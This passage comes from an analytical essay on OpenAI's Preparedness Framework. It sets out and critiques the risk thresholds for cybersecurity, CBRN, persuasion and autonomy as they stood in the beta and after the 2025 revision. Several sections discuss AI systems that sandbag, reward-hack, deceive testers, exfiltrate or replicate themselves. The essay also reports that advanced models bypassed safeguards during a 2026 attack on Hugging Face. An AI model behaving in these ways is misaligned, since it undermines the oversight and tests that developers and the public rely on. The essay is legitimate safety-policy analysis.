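OpenAI gave three reasons for grading the categories separately. First, a general test can miss the worst a model can do, because developers can often get better results from a model in one field by fine-tuning it (training it further) or using specially written prompts. Second, separate categories let OpenAI assign biologists to the biology tests and security experts to the hacking tests. Third, if a danger appeared in one field, OpenAI could address it with a measure aimed at that field and avoid more disruptive steps.

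OpenAI set a model's overall risk at its highest score in any category, rather than averaging the scores. A model that scored low on cybersecurity, persuasion and autonomy but high on CBRN would therefore face the rules for a high-risk model. OpenAI reasoned that capabilities in different fields might not improve at the same rate, so it was safer not to wait for all of them to rise together. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) welcomed this rule in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, one of the longest reviews of the beta.

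The weakness of this rule is that it doesn't combine moderate scores across categories. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, pointed out in feedback to OpenAI that a model just below the threshold in every category might be more dangerous than one over a single threshold. Yet the rule would let OpenAI release the first model and require it to hold back the second until safeguards lowered its score.

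Akash (2024), in the LessWrong post *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, worried that separate categories encourage narrow fixes. If a model can develop new biological weapons, its general scientific reasoning may be dangerous too, and training it to avoid weapons leaves that reasoning in place. Akash suggested that OpenAI supplement its categories with something like the AI Safety Levels in Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which roughly follow a model's general capability. Mowshowitz also leaned towards a category for raw capability and economic value, partly because people would be under pressure to hand decisions over to a very useful model.

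The beta framework offered some protection against narrow fixes because OpenAI would also score a model without safeguards, and that score determined whether it had to tighten its security. But a fix that lowered the one score that was too high could be enough to allow a release.

### What the four levels measure

OpenAI gave general definitions only for the two ends of the scale. "Low" meant that a category was not yet a significant problem, and "critical" meant the greatest possible concern. Medium and high were defined only within each category, though medium was also the limit for release and high the limit for further development. The line between low and medium therefore mattered much less than the other two, and crossing it triggered none of the three safety baselines.

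OpenAI wanted several levels so that it could see a threat coming and adjust its response as the threat grew. Akash instead liked that readers could see both which risks OpenAI would refuse to accept and how it expected the danger to develop before reaching that point. OpenAI acknowledged that the thresholds were speculative, so it left the details of the tests to the scorecard.

The levels rank risk without measuring it in any unit. The beta doesn't imply that the step from low to medium is as large as the one from high to critical, or that a high score in cybersecurity is as bad as a high score in CBRN. Mowshowitz would have preferred continuous scores. On a scale where low is 1 and critical is 4, he put GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, at perhaps 2.1 for cybersecurity and, with a question mark, 1.7 for CBRN.

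His reason was that models at 2.0 and 2.9 both count as medium, but he was comfortable releasing only the first. He also argued that no small team of testers can find everything that internet users will find after a release, so a model that tests just below high may well be high in practice. Decimals like these, including his own, are guesses because there is no agreed way to measure them. But the problem is real, and OpenAI could have dealt with it more simply by setting its test thresholds somewhat below the level it feared.

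The critical level also has no upper limit, so a model that barely qualifies gets the same rating as one that is far more dangerous. Mowshowitz asked what a fifth level would look like, one at which the developer should delete the model's weights as quickly as possible.

OpenAI called these "risk levels", but they grade capability. Almost every definition describes what a model can do or what it enables somebody else to do, and none of them gives the probability that anyone will do it. In most industries, risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. For a set of separate scenarios, the simplest version is:

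expected harm = the sum, over all scenarios, of probability × damage

SaferAI asked OpenAI to connect its levels to estimates of this kind, using the high level for CBRN as its example. In one scenario, an employee leaks the trained model and a terrorist uses it to create a new threat that kills 1 percent of the population. Analysts could estimate the chance of a leak from the record of comparable software companies, and ask experts about the steps for which no data exist. SaferAI thought that even a range as wide as 0.1 to 1 percent would be useful. One percent of the world's population is about 80 million people, so if the whole chain of events had a probability in that range, the expected number of deaths would be between 80,000 and 800,000. These figures are only illustrative, but they give people something more specific to debate than the word "high".

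OpenAI still had a decent reason to grade capability. It could test what a model can do before releasing it, but nobody had a record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to estimate a probability. SaferAI conceded that the first estimates would feel very noisy, but expected them to improve with practice, as they had in the nuclear industry.

Leaving likelihood out of the definitions caused some confusion within the beta. OpenAI suggested that limiting a model to trusted users could be enough to lower its risk level from high to medium. That might make misuse much less likely, but it does not change the model's capabilities, so its level should stay the same under definitions based purely on capability.

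### The cybersecurity levels

The cybersecurity category covers the use of a model to attack computer systems by stealing information, altering it or making a system unavailable. OpenAI dealt with how well it protects its own models separately, under its security rule.

The definitions use several security terms. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is a working method of taking advantage of it. A zero-day is a vulnerability the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists. A hardened target is a system deliberately made difficult to attack.

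At the low level, a model gives attackers meaningful help only with tasks that involve no programming, such as translation or data analysis, and can't meaningfully carry out parts of an attack itself. OpenAI accepted that these tasks can delay attackers considerably, but reasoned that they don't require very specialized skills. It also left out the discovery of vulnerabilities, because the harm at this stage comes from building an exploit and using it against somebody. A model that was good at finding flaws but very poor at exploiting them could therefore remain at low.

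At the medium level, a model makes the people who run cyberattacks more productive at key tasks, for example with a time saving of "more than 2x". These tasks include turning a known exploit into an attack, moving from one compromised machine to others, and avoiding detection. OpenAI reasoned that carrying out an attack is a scarce skill, learned mostly from experience, so a model that replaces or speeds up a professional would lead to more or better attacks. OpenAI meant this to include less sophisticated groups, possibly working for states, that rely on phishing and tools they have bought.

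A model reaches the high level for cybersecurity if it can find high-value flaws in hardened targets and show that they are exploitable, using software tools but without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can carry out the whole operation alone when given a detailed strategy. OpenAI's example of a high-value exploit was one that takes over an iPhone without its owner having to tap anything. Such exploits are scarce, and attackers of many skill levels could use them. Weaker exploits were already cheap to buy, so a model that produced more of them would not remove much of an obstacle.

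A model can also reach the critical level in two ways. It can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity "across all software projects", again without human intervention. Or it can devise and execute a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. OpenAI feared that a single actor with such a model could cause a catastrophe by breaking into military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure. It considered new methods of attack the most serious threat, since defenders can't predict them.

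The only number in these four definitions, the "2x" at the medium level, is imprecise. Saving twice the time a job takes is impossible, so "2x" presumably means that the work takes less than half as long. OpenAI did not say whose time counts, and experts and beginners may benefit very differently. It also matters whether the speed-up applies to one task or to the whole operation. If a model halves the time for a task that makes up a fifth of an attack, the whole attack takes only a tenth less time. OpenAI gave the figure only as an example.

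Some models fit none of the definitions. A model that could carry out parts of an attack but reduced the time a professional needs by only 30 percent would be too capable for low and wouldn't save enough time for medium. GPT-4 was also hard to place. Its poor results at exploiting flaws suggest a low rating, but Mowshowitz presumed it was medium.

The gap between medium and high is more worrying, because it decides whether OpenAI can release a model. Mowshowitz imagined a future GPT-5 that helped many people carry out high-value attacks they could not have managed before, though it needed some human input along the way and users needed ordinary skill in the field. He asked GPT-4 about releasing such a model and agreed with its answer that the decision was not obvious and would at least call for caution. The model would probably be rated medium under the beta framework, since both routes to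 high require it to work without human help, apart from a plan the attacker may supply at the start. If so, OpenAI could release it with no further mitigation.

I think the most serious problem with the cybersecurity scale is that the definition depends on whether a person is involved. A model that makes attackers ten times faster could do a great deal of damage even if a person has to approve each step.

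High and critical, by contrast, are close together. Mowshowitz noted that a model which met both conditions for high, where OpenAI required only one, would almost reach critical. He took this as a sign that the threshold for high was too high. He thought the threshold for critical was too high as well, and wanted to change "all software projects" to a majority of them, or even just a substantial percentage. He was right about the wording, because nobody can test a model on all software, and a model that could break into nine programs out of ten would be just as much of an emergency. The other route to critical partly solves the problem, because a model that planned and executed its own new attacks on hardened targets would qualify even if it failed to break into many programs.

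### The CBRN levels

The CBRN definitions are easier to follow because, for most of the scale, they vary only in how skilled the user must be and how new the threat is.

At the low level, a model offers information about as useful as what people can already get from textbooks and search engines. At medium, it gives experts in a relevant field meaningfully better help in creating a known threat. OpenAI considered the risk at this level limited because such experts already have the knowledge and a reputation, by which it presumably meant that they have a career to lose.

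From there, a model reaches high if it helps less skilled people do what experts could already do, or helps experts do something new. It reaches critical if it goes further in either direction. OpenAI also rates a model critical if, once connected to laboratory tools and equipment, it can complete the entire process of making a threat without a skilled user.

| Who the model enables | Known threat | Novel threat | Highly dangerous novel threat |
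|---|---|---|---|
| An expert | Medium | High | Critical |
| Someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course | High | Not specified | Not specified |
| Anyone | Critical | Not specified | Not specified |
| Nobody: the model completes the process with equipment | Critical, if regulated | Critical | Critical |

The unspecified cells matter little, because a model that enables a beginner to create a highly dangerous novel threat surely enables an expert to do so too, and enabling an expert is already enough for a critical rating.

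OpenAI's benchmark for a "highly dangerous" threat was a new agent comparable to those in Class A of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which spread easily and have high mortality. OpenAI wrote that such an agent could kill millions of people. It rated a weaker novel threat as high risk because it would be an early sign of worse ones, against which vaccines and other defences might be weak or missing. It also said that putting these weapons within reach of people with basic training would require "drastic action", especially for biological and chemical threats, whose materials are easier to obtain.

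The user's skill partly substitutes for the probability that a proper risk estimate would include, because the more people can make a weapon, the more likely it is that one of them wants to. But OpenAI did not estimate how many people belong to each skill group, and the steps between the groups are very uneven.

Graduate students, laboratory technicians and everyone with a biology degree fall between an expert and someone who has taken one introductory course. If a model helps people with a degree but not people with one course, it isn't clear whether its risk is medium or high, and OpenAI could release it only if the risk is medium. The next step, from one course to "anyone", is tiny. Mowshowitz thought there might be no difference, because GPT-4 and a digital textbook already made an introductory course fairly easy. He bet that a few billion people could get through the relevant parts in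 six months.

He also saw little difference between a novel threat and a highly dangerous one. He guessed that if a model could produce the weaker kind during OpenAI's tests, a dedicated expert could get the stronger kind out of it. He called the thresholds "a bit of a mess" and wanted each of these pairs to share a level, either high or critical. The only distinction he found clearly useful was the route for fully automated production.

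His argument is more convincing about the user's skill than about novelty. A threat that could kill millions is far more harmful than a weak new one, and OpenAI wanted the weaker threat to serve as a warning. But a warning helps only if it comes early enough, and OpenAI did not estimate how much time would separate the two.

CBRN risks are harder to measure than cybersecurity risks. Testers can let a model attack a computer set up for the purpose, but they can't ask people to make a weapon to see whether it works, so they rely on substitutes, such as comparing the plans people write with and without a model's help. The framework also doesn't quantify "meaningfully improved assistance", which makes an inconclusive result like that of OpenAI's January 2024 biology study hard to grade.

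Mowshowitz reported a harsher verdict from Gunn, a biologist with a PhD, who called the proposed evaluation process nonsense that OpenAI had apparently written without asking a scientist. Mowshowitz found this a little unfair because he thought Gunn was judging the document as a procedure ready to run, which OpenAI had not yet tried to write. He agreed that OpenAI needed to consult scientists and produce a usable version.

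SaferAI objected to OpenAI's risk thresholds. It considered it unacceptable that OpenAI could use its existing security while training a model able to help an undergraduate make a biological weapon. OpenAI had in fact promised stronger security for any model at the high level, but had not specified how strong. SaferAI wanted military-grade protection at the high level and protection as good as Google's at the medium level.

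These critics wanted OpenAI to keep the scale and improve it. *Scaling AI Safely*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists on the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic, likewise judged such policies beneficial on balance. OpenAI had invited comments on the beta by email but does not appear to have publicly answered these objections.

### How OpenAI redrew the two categories in 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote both categories, and several of the changes were to passages the critics had picked out. OpenAI credited outside consultations and publications in general terms.

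OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels, saying they had played no operational part in its preparedness work. Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, granted that they could be called non-functional, since every model OpenAI would build is at least low in every category. But outsiders could no longer use a move from low to medium as a sign that a model was getting closer to the high level.

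OpenAI also defined the remaining levels, high and critical, in general terms for the first time. High now referred to capabilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and critical to those that create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. This is an improvement on the beta, where the two levels often differed only in degree.

The tripwire test gave way to five criteria for tracking a capability:

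- There is a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure the capability with tests that closely track the danger.
- The harm would be severe, as OpenAI defines it.
- The harm is "net new", meaning that people could not cause it in the same way, at the same scale or as cheaply with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

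OpenAI said it moved nuclear and radiological threats to its Research Categories because much of the expertise needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so it could not fully study the danger outside a classified setting. Under the new criteria, the problem was presumably that the danger was hard to measure. The physical barriers are also high, since a bomb requires fissile material and specialized equipment.

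This left a category for biological and chemical threats. OpenAI chose to focus on biological tests and use them as indicators for both, because biological attacks could be worse. That priority is sensible, but relying on one field's tests for both is in tension with the beta's argument that capabilities in different fields may improve at different rates. Biological tests could miss a model that is unusually capable in chemistry.

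A model now reaches the high level in this category if it gives novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI measures that help against unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The beta used "existing resources" as its baseline, which would eventually have included AI models as people came to use them for routine reference. A new model might then have looked harmless merely because it was no more helpful than the last one, a problem the fixed date avoids.

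OpenAI kept two of the three criteria for the critical level. A model still qualifies if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can use equipment to complete the whole process of creating a threat, though the second criterion now covers only biological threats. OpenAI removed the criterion for a model that enables "anyone" to create a known threat. This eliminated the thin distinction between "anyone" and a student who has taken one course, but it also made the framework more permissive, because giving anyone that ability is no longer enough for a model to reach critical. OpenAI also removed the criterion for less dangerous novel threats from the high level, and with it the early warning that the beta was meant to provide.

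AI Lab Watch also found the new high level unclear about what share of novices a model must enable, which could be 0.01 percent or all of them. The beta had the same problem. Even 0.01 percent would matter if millions of people had access to the model.

Under the new wording, a model reaches high in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, including by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. This threshold is lower than the beta's, which required hardened targets and high-value exploits. But AI Lab Watch called the new wording vague and made much the same complaint as Mowshowitz had in 2023, that AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates anything. OpenAI might still be able to rate such a model high, because the wording introduces the two kinds of automation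 with "including", but it isn't obliged to.

For the critical level, OpenAI replaced "all software projects" with "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is close in spirit to what Mowshowitz had requested. It did not change the other route to that level, a new attack from only a broad goal. It also seems to have overlooked the description of the associated risk, which still refers to exploits "for all software".

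The narrower wording mattered when OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first critical model in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems, which is almost exactly the 2025 definition. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that another model with the same rating helped develop exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the kernel of the Linux operating system. That is far short of all software, and under the beta OpenAI would have had to rely on the other route to call either model critical. By September 2026 OpenAI was already changing the rules again, as Constantin (2026) had reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

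## The persuasion and model autonomy categories

OpenAI made larger changes to the other two categories in 2025, removing persuasion from the framework and splitting model autonomy into three parts, only one of which it continued to track closely. Both categories had been hard to grade from the start.

### Persuasion at almost no cost

In the beta, OpenAI described persuasion as the risk of a model convincing people to change their beliefs or act on what it generates, whether a fixed text or a conversation. It graded a model by the best human persuasive content the model could "commoditize", or produce at almost no cost. Strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes people a lot of effort. OpenAI's examples were a one-to-one conversation with a grassroots campaigner and a highly polished podcast.

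By this measure, a model can be dangerous even if it is no more eloquent than a person. A campaign with enough volunteers to visit ten thousand voters could use a model to talk to ten million.

At the low level, a model persuades about as well as a low-quality article. Such articles are already everywhere and have little effect, so OpenAI thought that a free supply of them would change almost nothing. At medium, a model persuades about as well as typical human-written content, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a random ordinary person. OpenAI compared the effect on politics, marketing and scams to that of hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce". Medium was also the highest level at which OpenAI was prepared to release a model.

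A model reaches the high level in the persuasion category if its content is as persuasive as "a country-wide change agent". OpenAI thought such a model could dramatically affect elections. A model reaches the critical level if it can convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest. OpenAI called this a superhuman threat and a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. Altman seems to have taken the possibility seriously. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* quotes a recent tweet in which he said he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion".

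### Why the top two levels are hard to test

OpenAI did not define "country-wide change agent". Mowshowitz took it to mean the people and groups who actually persuade others at scale, and he wanted to know how many people a model should be able to persuade, of what, and under what conditions. OpenAI's rationale for the level doesn't clarify the term. It says only that such a model would have a similar risk profile to a country-wide change agent.

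Even a clear definition would be difficult to test. Testers could compare how volunteers respond to a popular politician's speech and a model's speech, but that would leave out most of what makes the politician influential, such as reputation, allies and airtime. Small effects also matter more across a country than in an experiment. A message that sways one reader in a hundred would seem weak in a trial of 500 people but could decide a close election if everybody read it.

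Testing directly for the critical level would also be ethically problematic, since it would mean persuading volunteers to act against their own interests. The testers would be at risk too, because a model at this level could persuade "almost anyone". Mowshowitz argued that no interaction with a model near this level is safe, especially if the model can persuade people that it isn't critical. He added that tests tend to leave out much of what a persuader could use in the real world, such as voice, pictures, months of contact, blackmail and bribery.

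### Deception as a form of persuasion

OpenAI classed its tests of deception and social engineering as persuasion in a one-sentence note that gave no reason. It probably did so because these tests, like the others in the category, measure how often a model succeeds in getting a person to do something. In OpenAI's examples, a model writes phishing emails, submits subtly dangerous research proposals to a biology laboratory, or tries to talk employees into copying its weights to a new location.

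The persuasion levels grade how strongly content affects an audience. This works well enough if the worry is a criminal with a persuasive tool, but it doesn't cover a model that deceives its developers without anyone asking it to. A model that wrote dull opinion pieces but concealed its abilities from testers would score low on persuasion. Its scores in the other categories would also be unreliable, because they all depend on tests.

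The beta had no separate level for deceiving the developer, but it did address the problem in part. One sample test under autonomy was for reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task as intended, and OpenAI wanted evidence of alignment before it would trust a critical model. In 2025 OpenAI covered deception of the developer under two of the new research categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards. If a model might be sandbagging, OpenAI planned either to find a test that overcame it or to assume that the model was as capable as it plausibly could be.

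### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI would stop assessing persuasion before release and watch for violations afterwards.

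OpenAI gave two reasons in the framework. It believed many of the challenges needed society-wide solutions, and cited its work with C2PA, a group that sets standards for labelling the origin of media, and on state legislation in Florida and California. It also wrote that persuasion did not fit the framework's five criteria for severe harm, but did not say which ones it failed to meet.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, could find only one possible reason for leaving out persuasion, the rule that a harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. He accepted the rule's purpose, agreeing that a company can reasonably leave out harms that people can fix once they notice them. But he objected that persuasion could remove people's desire to fix the harm. He also doubted that society could cope with a model at the critical level.

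Several specialists who spoke to Goldman and Kahn also objected to the decision. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that fights AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, said it ignored context, because persuasion may be much more dangerous for children or for people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally about companies downgrading risks just as their systems come close to posing them.

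An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the change, saying that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambivalent than weapons or hacking. His argument has some merit. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that chatbots could get people to question conspiracy theories, and a model good at this would score as high on the beta's scale as one equally good at spreading them.

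Difficulty of measurement is a poor reason to drop persuasion completely, because OpenAI had just created the research categories for cases like this and left persuasion out of those too. In 2023, it had used persuasion for the beta's first worked example of a high-risk model, and roughly 70 percent of entrants to its public challenge had stressed the danger of persuasion. OpenAI did not explain why it excluded persuasion even from the research categories in 2025, after saying in 2023 that the capability could control nation-states.

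### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), a June 2026 preprint that was later revised, provided better evidence on persuasion. It reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about something neutral.

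The human opponents included elite debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but they lost, as did every other group.

| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
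| Ordinary people picked at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching narrowed the gap, but the debaters' improvement was too small to be statistically significant.

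The AI only tied with the coached debaters when the researchers limited its replies to a similar length and speed. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues think the unrestricted AI won largely because it made more claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 for the restricted version. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

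This fits the beta's emphasis on cheap content fairly well, because the AI's main strength was the amount it could write. It also suggests that slowing a chatbot down would be an effective safeguard, but almost nobody would want one that took a minute and a half to write fifty words, since it would be useless for most other work.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders, who came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, increased the average gift by about 7p compared with the control group. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21p. The beta's examples included a very similar donations test, with a made-up result in which the model did no better than people. The experiments therefore weaken the claim that testing persuasion before release is impractical, at least below the top two levels.

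The grade the beta would have given these models is less clear. They easily beat a random ordinary person, one of the benchmarks for medium. They were nowhere near critical, since about half of the people who initially opposed a position still didn't support it after talking to the AI. High lies somewhere between the persuasiveness of a typical conversation and that of a national leader, and the beta gives no guidance on whether beating champion debaters is enough. If OpenAI had rated the models medium, it could have released them without further safeguards. Keeping the category would have obliged OpenAI to look for this ability, but might not have stopped any release.

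OpenAI can also point to how quickly the effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The median conversation in the first study lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would talk to a political chatbot for that long unless somebody paid them. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that reaching people may matter more than persuading them well.

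Persuasion that fades can still affect an election if it lasts until people vote. The experiments also can't show what happens to someone who talks to the same chatbot every evening.

The Model Spec now covers some of what the persuasion category used to cover. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI reorganized the document on 29 October 2026 around five values, including honesty and transparency, and human agency. OpenAI also said that its models do not yet fully reflect the document. Relying on a description of good behaviour has this weakness, because a limit on capability would still apply when a model behaved badly.

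### The autonomy levels

At the beta framework's low risk level for autonomy, a model takes single actions when somebody explicitly tells it to. OpenAI considered this safe because the action is generally clear and its outcome easy to understand.

A model reaches medium if it can reliably chain different actions and acquire resources, for example by renting a server or completing a job on the freelance site Fiverr. It also reaches medium if it can complete well-specified coding tasks in a small project built for the purpose, using basic scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps).

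A model reaches the high level if it can carry out new, open-ended machine-learning tasks in a company's production code, and if that work is a significant step towards improving the model itself. In OpenAI's example, the model writes a change to the company's code that trains a new model to be better at editing code. OpenAI expected this ability to speed up research immediately. It did not rate the ability as critical because the model might not be able to sustain the improvements and would still depend on people for computing power.

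There are three ways to reach critical:

- The model can survive and copy itself outside the company, at a profit and with minimal instruction.
- It can exfiltrate itself despite the security in place at the time.
- It can do AI research with full autonomy, for example by finding and confirming a twofold improvement in compute efficiency.

A twofold improvement in compute efficiency means getting the same result from half the computing power. OpenAI worried that a model able to find such an improvement by itself could set off an "intelligence explosion". It defined this in a footnote as a cycle in which a system improves itself and so gets better at improving itself further, until the gains come faster than people can anticipate or react.

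Whether such a cycle runs away depends on whether each improvement makes the next one quicker. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a time T, and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before. If r is less than 1, the total time for any number of doublings stays below:

T / (1 − r)

If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before (r = 0.5), the doublings take 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and their total never exceeds a year. In practice, a shortage of chips or ideas would interrupt them. If r is 1.5, perhaps because the easy discoveries come first, the doublings take 6, 9 and 13.5 months, and progress slows. A model that finds one twofold gain has shown that it can begin the cycle, but a single gain gives no information about r. OpenAI was right not to wait for a second gain before calling such a model critical.

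Mowshowitz thought autonomy was probably the most important of the four categories and that its thresholds were too high. He called each of the three critical conditions a "five-alarm fire" and would have stopped development at the high level. He was particularly struck by the wording on exfiltration. If a model can escape under prevailing security, and that is the security OpenAI has, the model may already have escaped. The condition also depends as much on OpenAI's security as on the model, so OpenAI could lower a model's grade by improving its security. That is a reasonable way to grade risk, though the same model would become critical again on a less secure system.

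### A tool for misuse and a system beyond control

The autonomy category covers both a criminal who tells a model to run thousands of scams and a model that escapes to pursue a goal. One test can address both risks if the model fails it, because a model that really can't rent a server can't rent one for a criminal or for itself.

Once the model passes, the two dangers need different tests. To find out whether a criminal could use it, testers can ask it to do the job and check whether safeguards stop it. To assess the danger of the model acting on its own, they also need to find out what it would try to do without instructions, and it might behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested.

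The distinction also affects the score after mitigation. In one of OpenAI's sample results, a model completes some freelance jobs with help, and safeguards reduce its success rate to zero. If the safeguard is training the model to refuse, the zero is good evidence that ordinary customers can't get it to do the work. It is much weaker evidence that a model with its own aims couldn't do the work, since the model could refuse a tester's request and still be capable of it. Limiting access to trusted customers also doesn't help if the model causes trouble inside OpenAI before its release.

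In 2025, OpenAI separated the danger of malicious users more clearly from the danger of a misaligned model. It could argue that it had guarded against malicious users because the model reliably refuses harmful requests, monitoring would catch misuse in time, or only trustworthy people have access. It could argue that it had guarded against a misaligned model because the model can't act alone, the model consistently follows human values or instructions, overseers would stop it, or the system gives it no means of causing harm.

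Mowshowitz considered none of this sufficient and noted that OpenAI specifically required misalignment safeguards only for high-risk cybersecurity models. He would also have required them for models rated high in self-improvement or biology. OpenAI partly addressed this elsewhere in the document by listing a report on misalignment safeguards for any high or critical model as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy.

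### How OpenAI split the autonomy category

In the same revision, OpenAI split the model autonomy category according to how well it understood each danger. It kept AI self-improvement as a tracked category because a rapid acceleration in capabilities could be impossible to remedy and required its own tests. It judged the threat models for long-range autonomy and for autonomous replication and adaptation too immature to make either a tracked category.

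| Ability in the beta | Level in the beta | Treatment from April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning work on production code | High | AI self-improvement, with a new threshold for high |
| Fully autonomous AI research | Critical | AI self-improvement, with a new threshold for critical |
| Survival and replication outside the company | Critical | Research category |
| Self-exfiltration | Critical | No threshold of its own, though cybersecurity partly covers it |

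A model now reaches high in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would, compared with how they worked in 2024. Mowshowitz observed that being as useful as an assistant is easier than doing the assistant's whole job. He also thought that models would already have been close to the threshold in April 2025 if OpenAI had measured from 2021, as it did for biological help.

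OpenAI's critical threshold required either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a fivefold acceleration of progress. The second condition means producing a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in about four weeks and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI called this condition a lagging indicator. Mowshowitz calculated that at least three generations, and probably four or more, would pass before anyone could confirm it, since each new model could speed up the next. He wrote that confirmation would then come "way too late."

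These thresholds are more permissive than the old ones and let research go much further before OpenAI has to stop. Under the beta, a model that found and confirmed a twofold efficiency gain by itself would have been critical, and OpenAI would have had to reduce the risk before developing the model further. Under the 2025 wording, that model might reach only high, where the specific guideline for self-improvement is stronger security. The new thresholds do give testers a measure closer to what matters, the speed of research as a whole.

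OpenAI's decision on replication is easier to defend, though not completely. OpenAI defined the new research category as replication that causes severe harm without using any ability it tracked elsewhere, so a model that escaped by hacking would fall under cybersecurity. Mowshowitz replied that models were already close to replicating themselves, citing RepliBench, a benchmark published that week. He also argued that a company can't defend only against attacks it can describe in detail.

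Long-range autonomy became a practical problem sooner than its place in the framework suggested. OpenAI defined it as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came close to that description. According to CNA, the case showed how advanced models can break rules or bypass safeguards while pursuing assigned goals. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that by August OpenAI was strengthening its monitoring and adding alignment safeguards earlier in development.

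## The scorecard and the tests behind it

OpenAI planned to place a model on each of these scales by running the same tests on two versions, one without safeguards and one with them. The pre-mitigation score shows roughly what a thief could do with the model's weights, so OpenAI would use it to decide how much security the model needed and which safeguards to develop. The post-mitigation score describes the model as OpenAI would run it, and release depended on that score.

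OpenAI wanted the tests to show the "worst known case" for the version without safeguards. Testers would write prompts designed for base models, which have not had the training that turns them into helpful and cautious assistants. They would also fine-tune copies for the misuse being tested, for example to make one as good as possible at hacking. This is more work than testing the finished product, but testers can't learn from a refusal what the model could do once somebody had trained the refusals away.

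The word "known" is the weak point, because a score reflects the best techniques the testers have found so far and can rise even if the model stays the same. In one of the beta's example scenarios, the Preparedness team discovers a much better way of prompting and then forecasts that cybersecurity risk will reach critical within six months. Testers also had to look for the worst case in the safeguarded version, by trying to get round the safeguards as a determined attacker would.

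OpenAI promised to repeat the tests as often as it took to catch any "non-trivial" change in capability. That included testing before, during and after training, after any major algorithmic breakthrough, and whenever effective compute more than doubled. OpenAI did not define effective compute in the beta, but the term usually means the computing power that goes into training, adjusted for better methods:

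effective compute = computing power × efficiency of the training method

If a developer triples its computing power and also finds a method that needs half as much for the same result, effective compute rises sixfold. If effective compute reaches ten times that of the last tested model during a training run, it doubles three times, so the rule would require about three rounds of tests before the final one.

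A model can still cross a threshold soon after one round of testing and be well past it by the next. Stein-Perlman pointed out in his review of the beta that Anthropic built in a safety buffer by designing its tests to trigger slightly below the capability it was worried about. OpenAI promised to forecast risk, partly because stronger security takes a long time to build, but it had no equivalent buffer.

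### The illustrative scorecard

In the beta, OpenAI included this example of what a completed scorecard might look like:

| Tracked risk category | Pre-mitigation level | Post-mitigation level |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Medium | Low |
| Model autonomy | Medium | Low |
| Cybersecurity | Low | Low |
| CBRN | Low | Low |
| Unknown unknowns | Low | Low |

OpenAI labelled the table a template and warned that every detail was purely illustrative. None of the levels came from a real test, so they are not evidence about GPT-4 or any other model. They are easy to misread because they look plausible for a model of late 2023.

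OpenAI also listed sample tests for the four main categories, with invented results to match the levels. One from each gives a fair idea of the rest:

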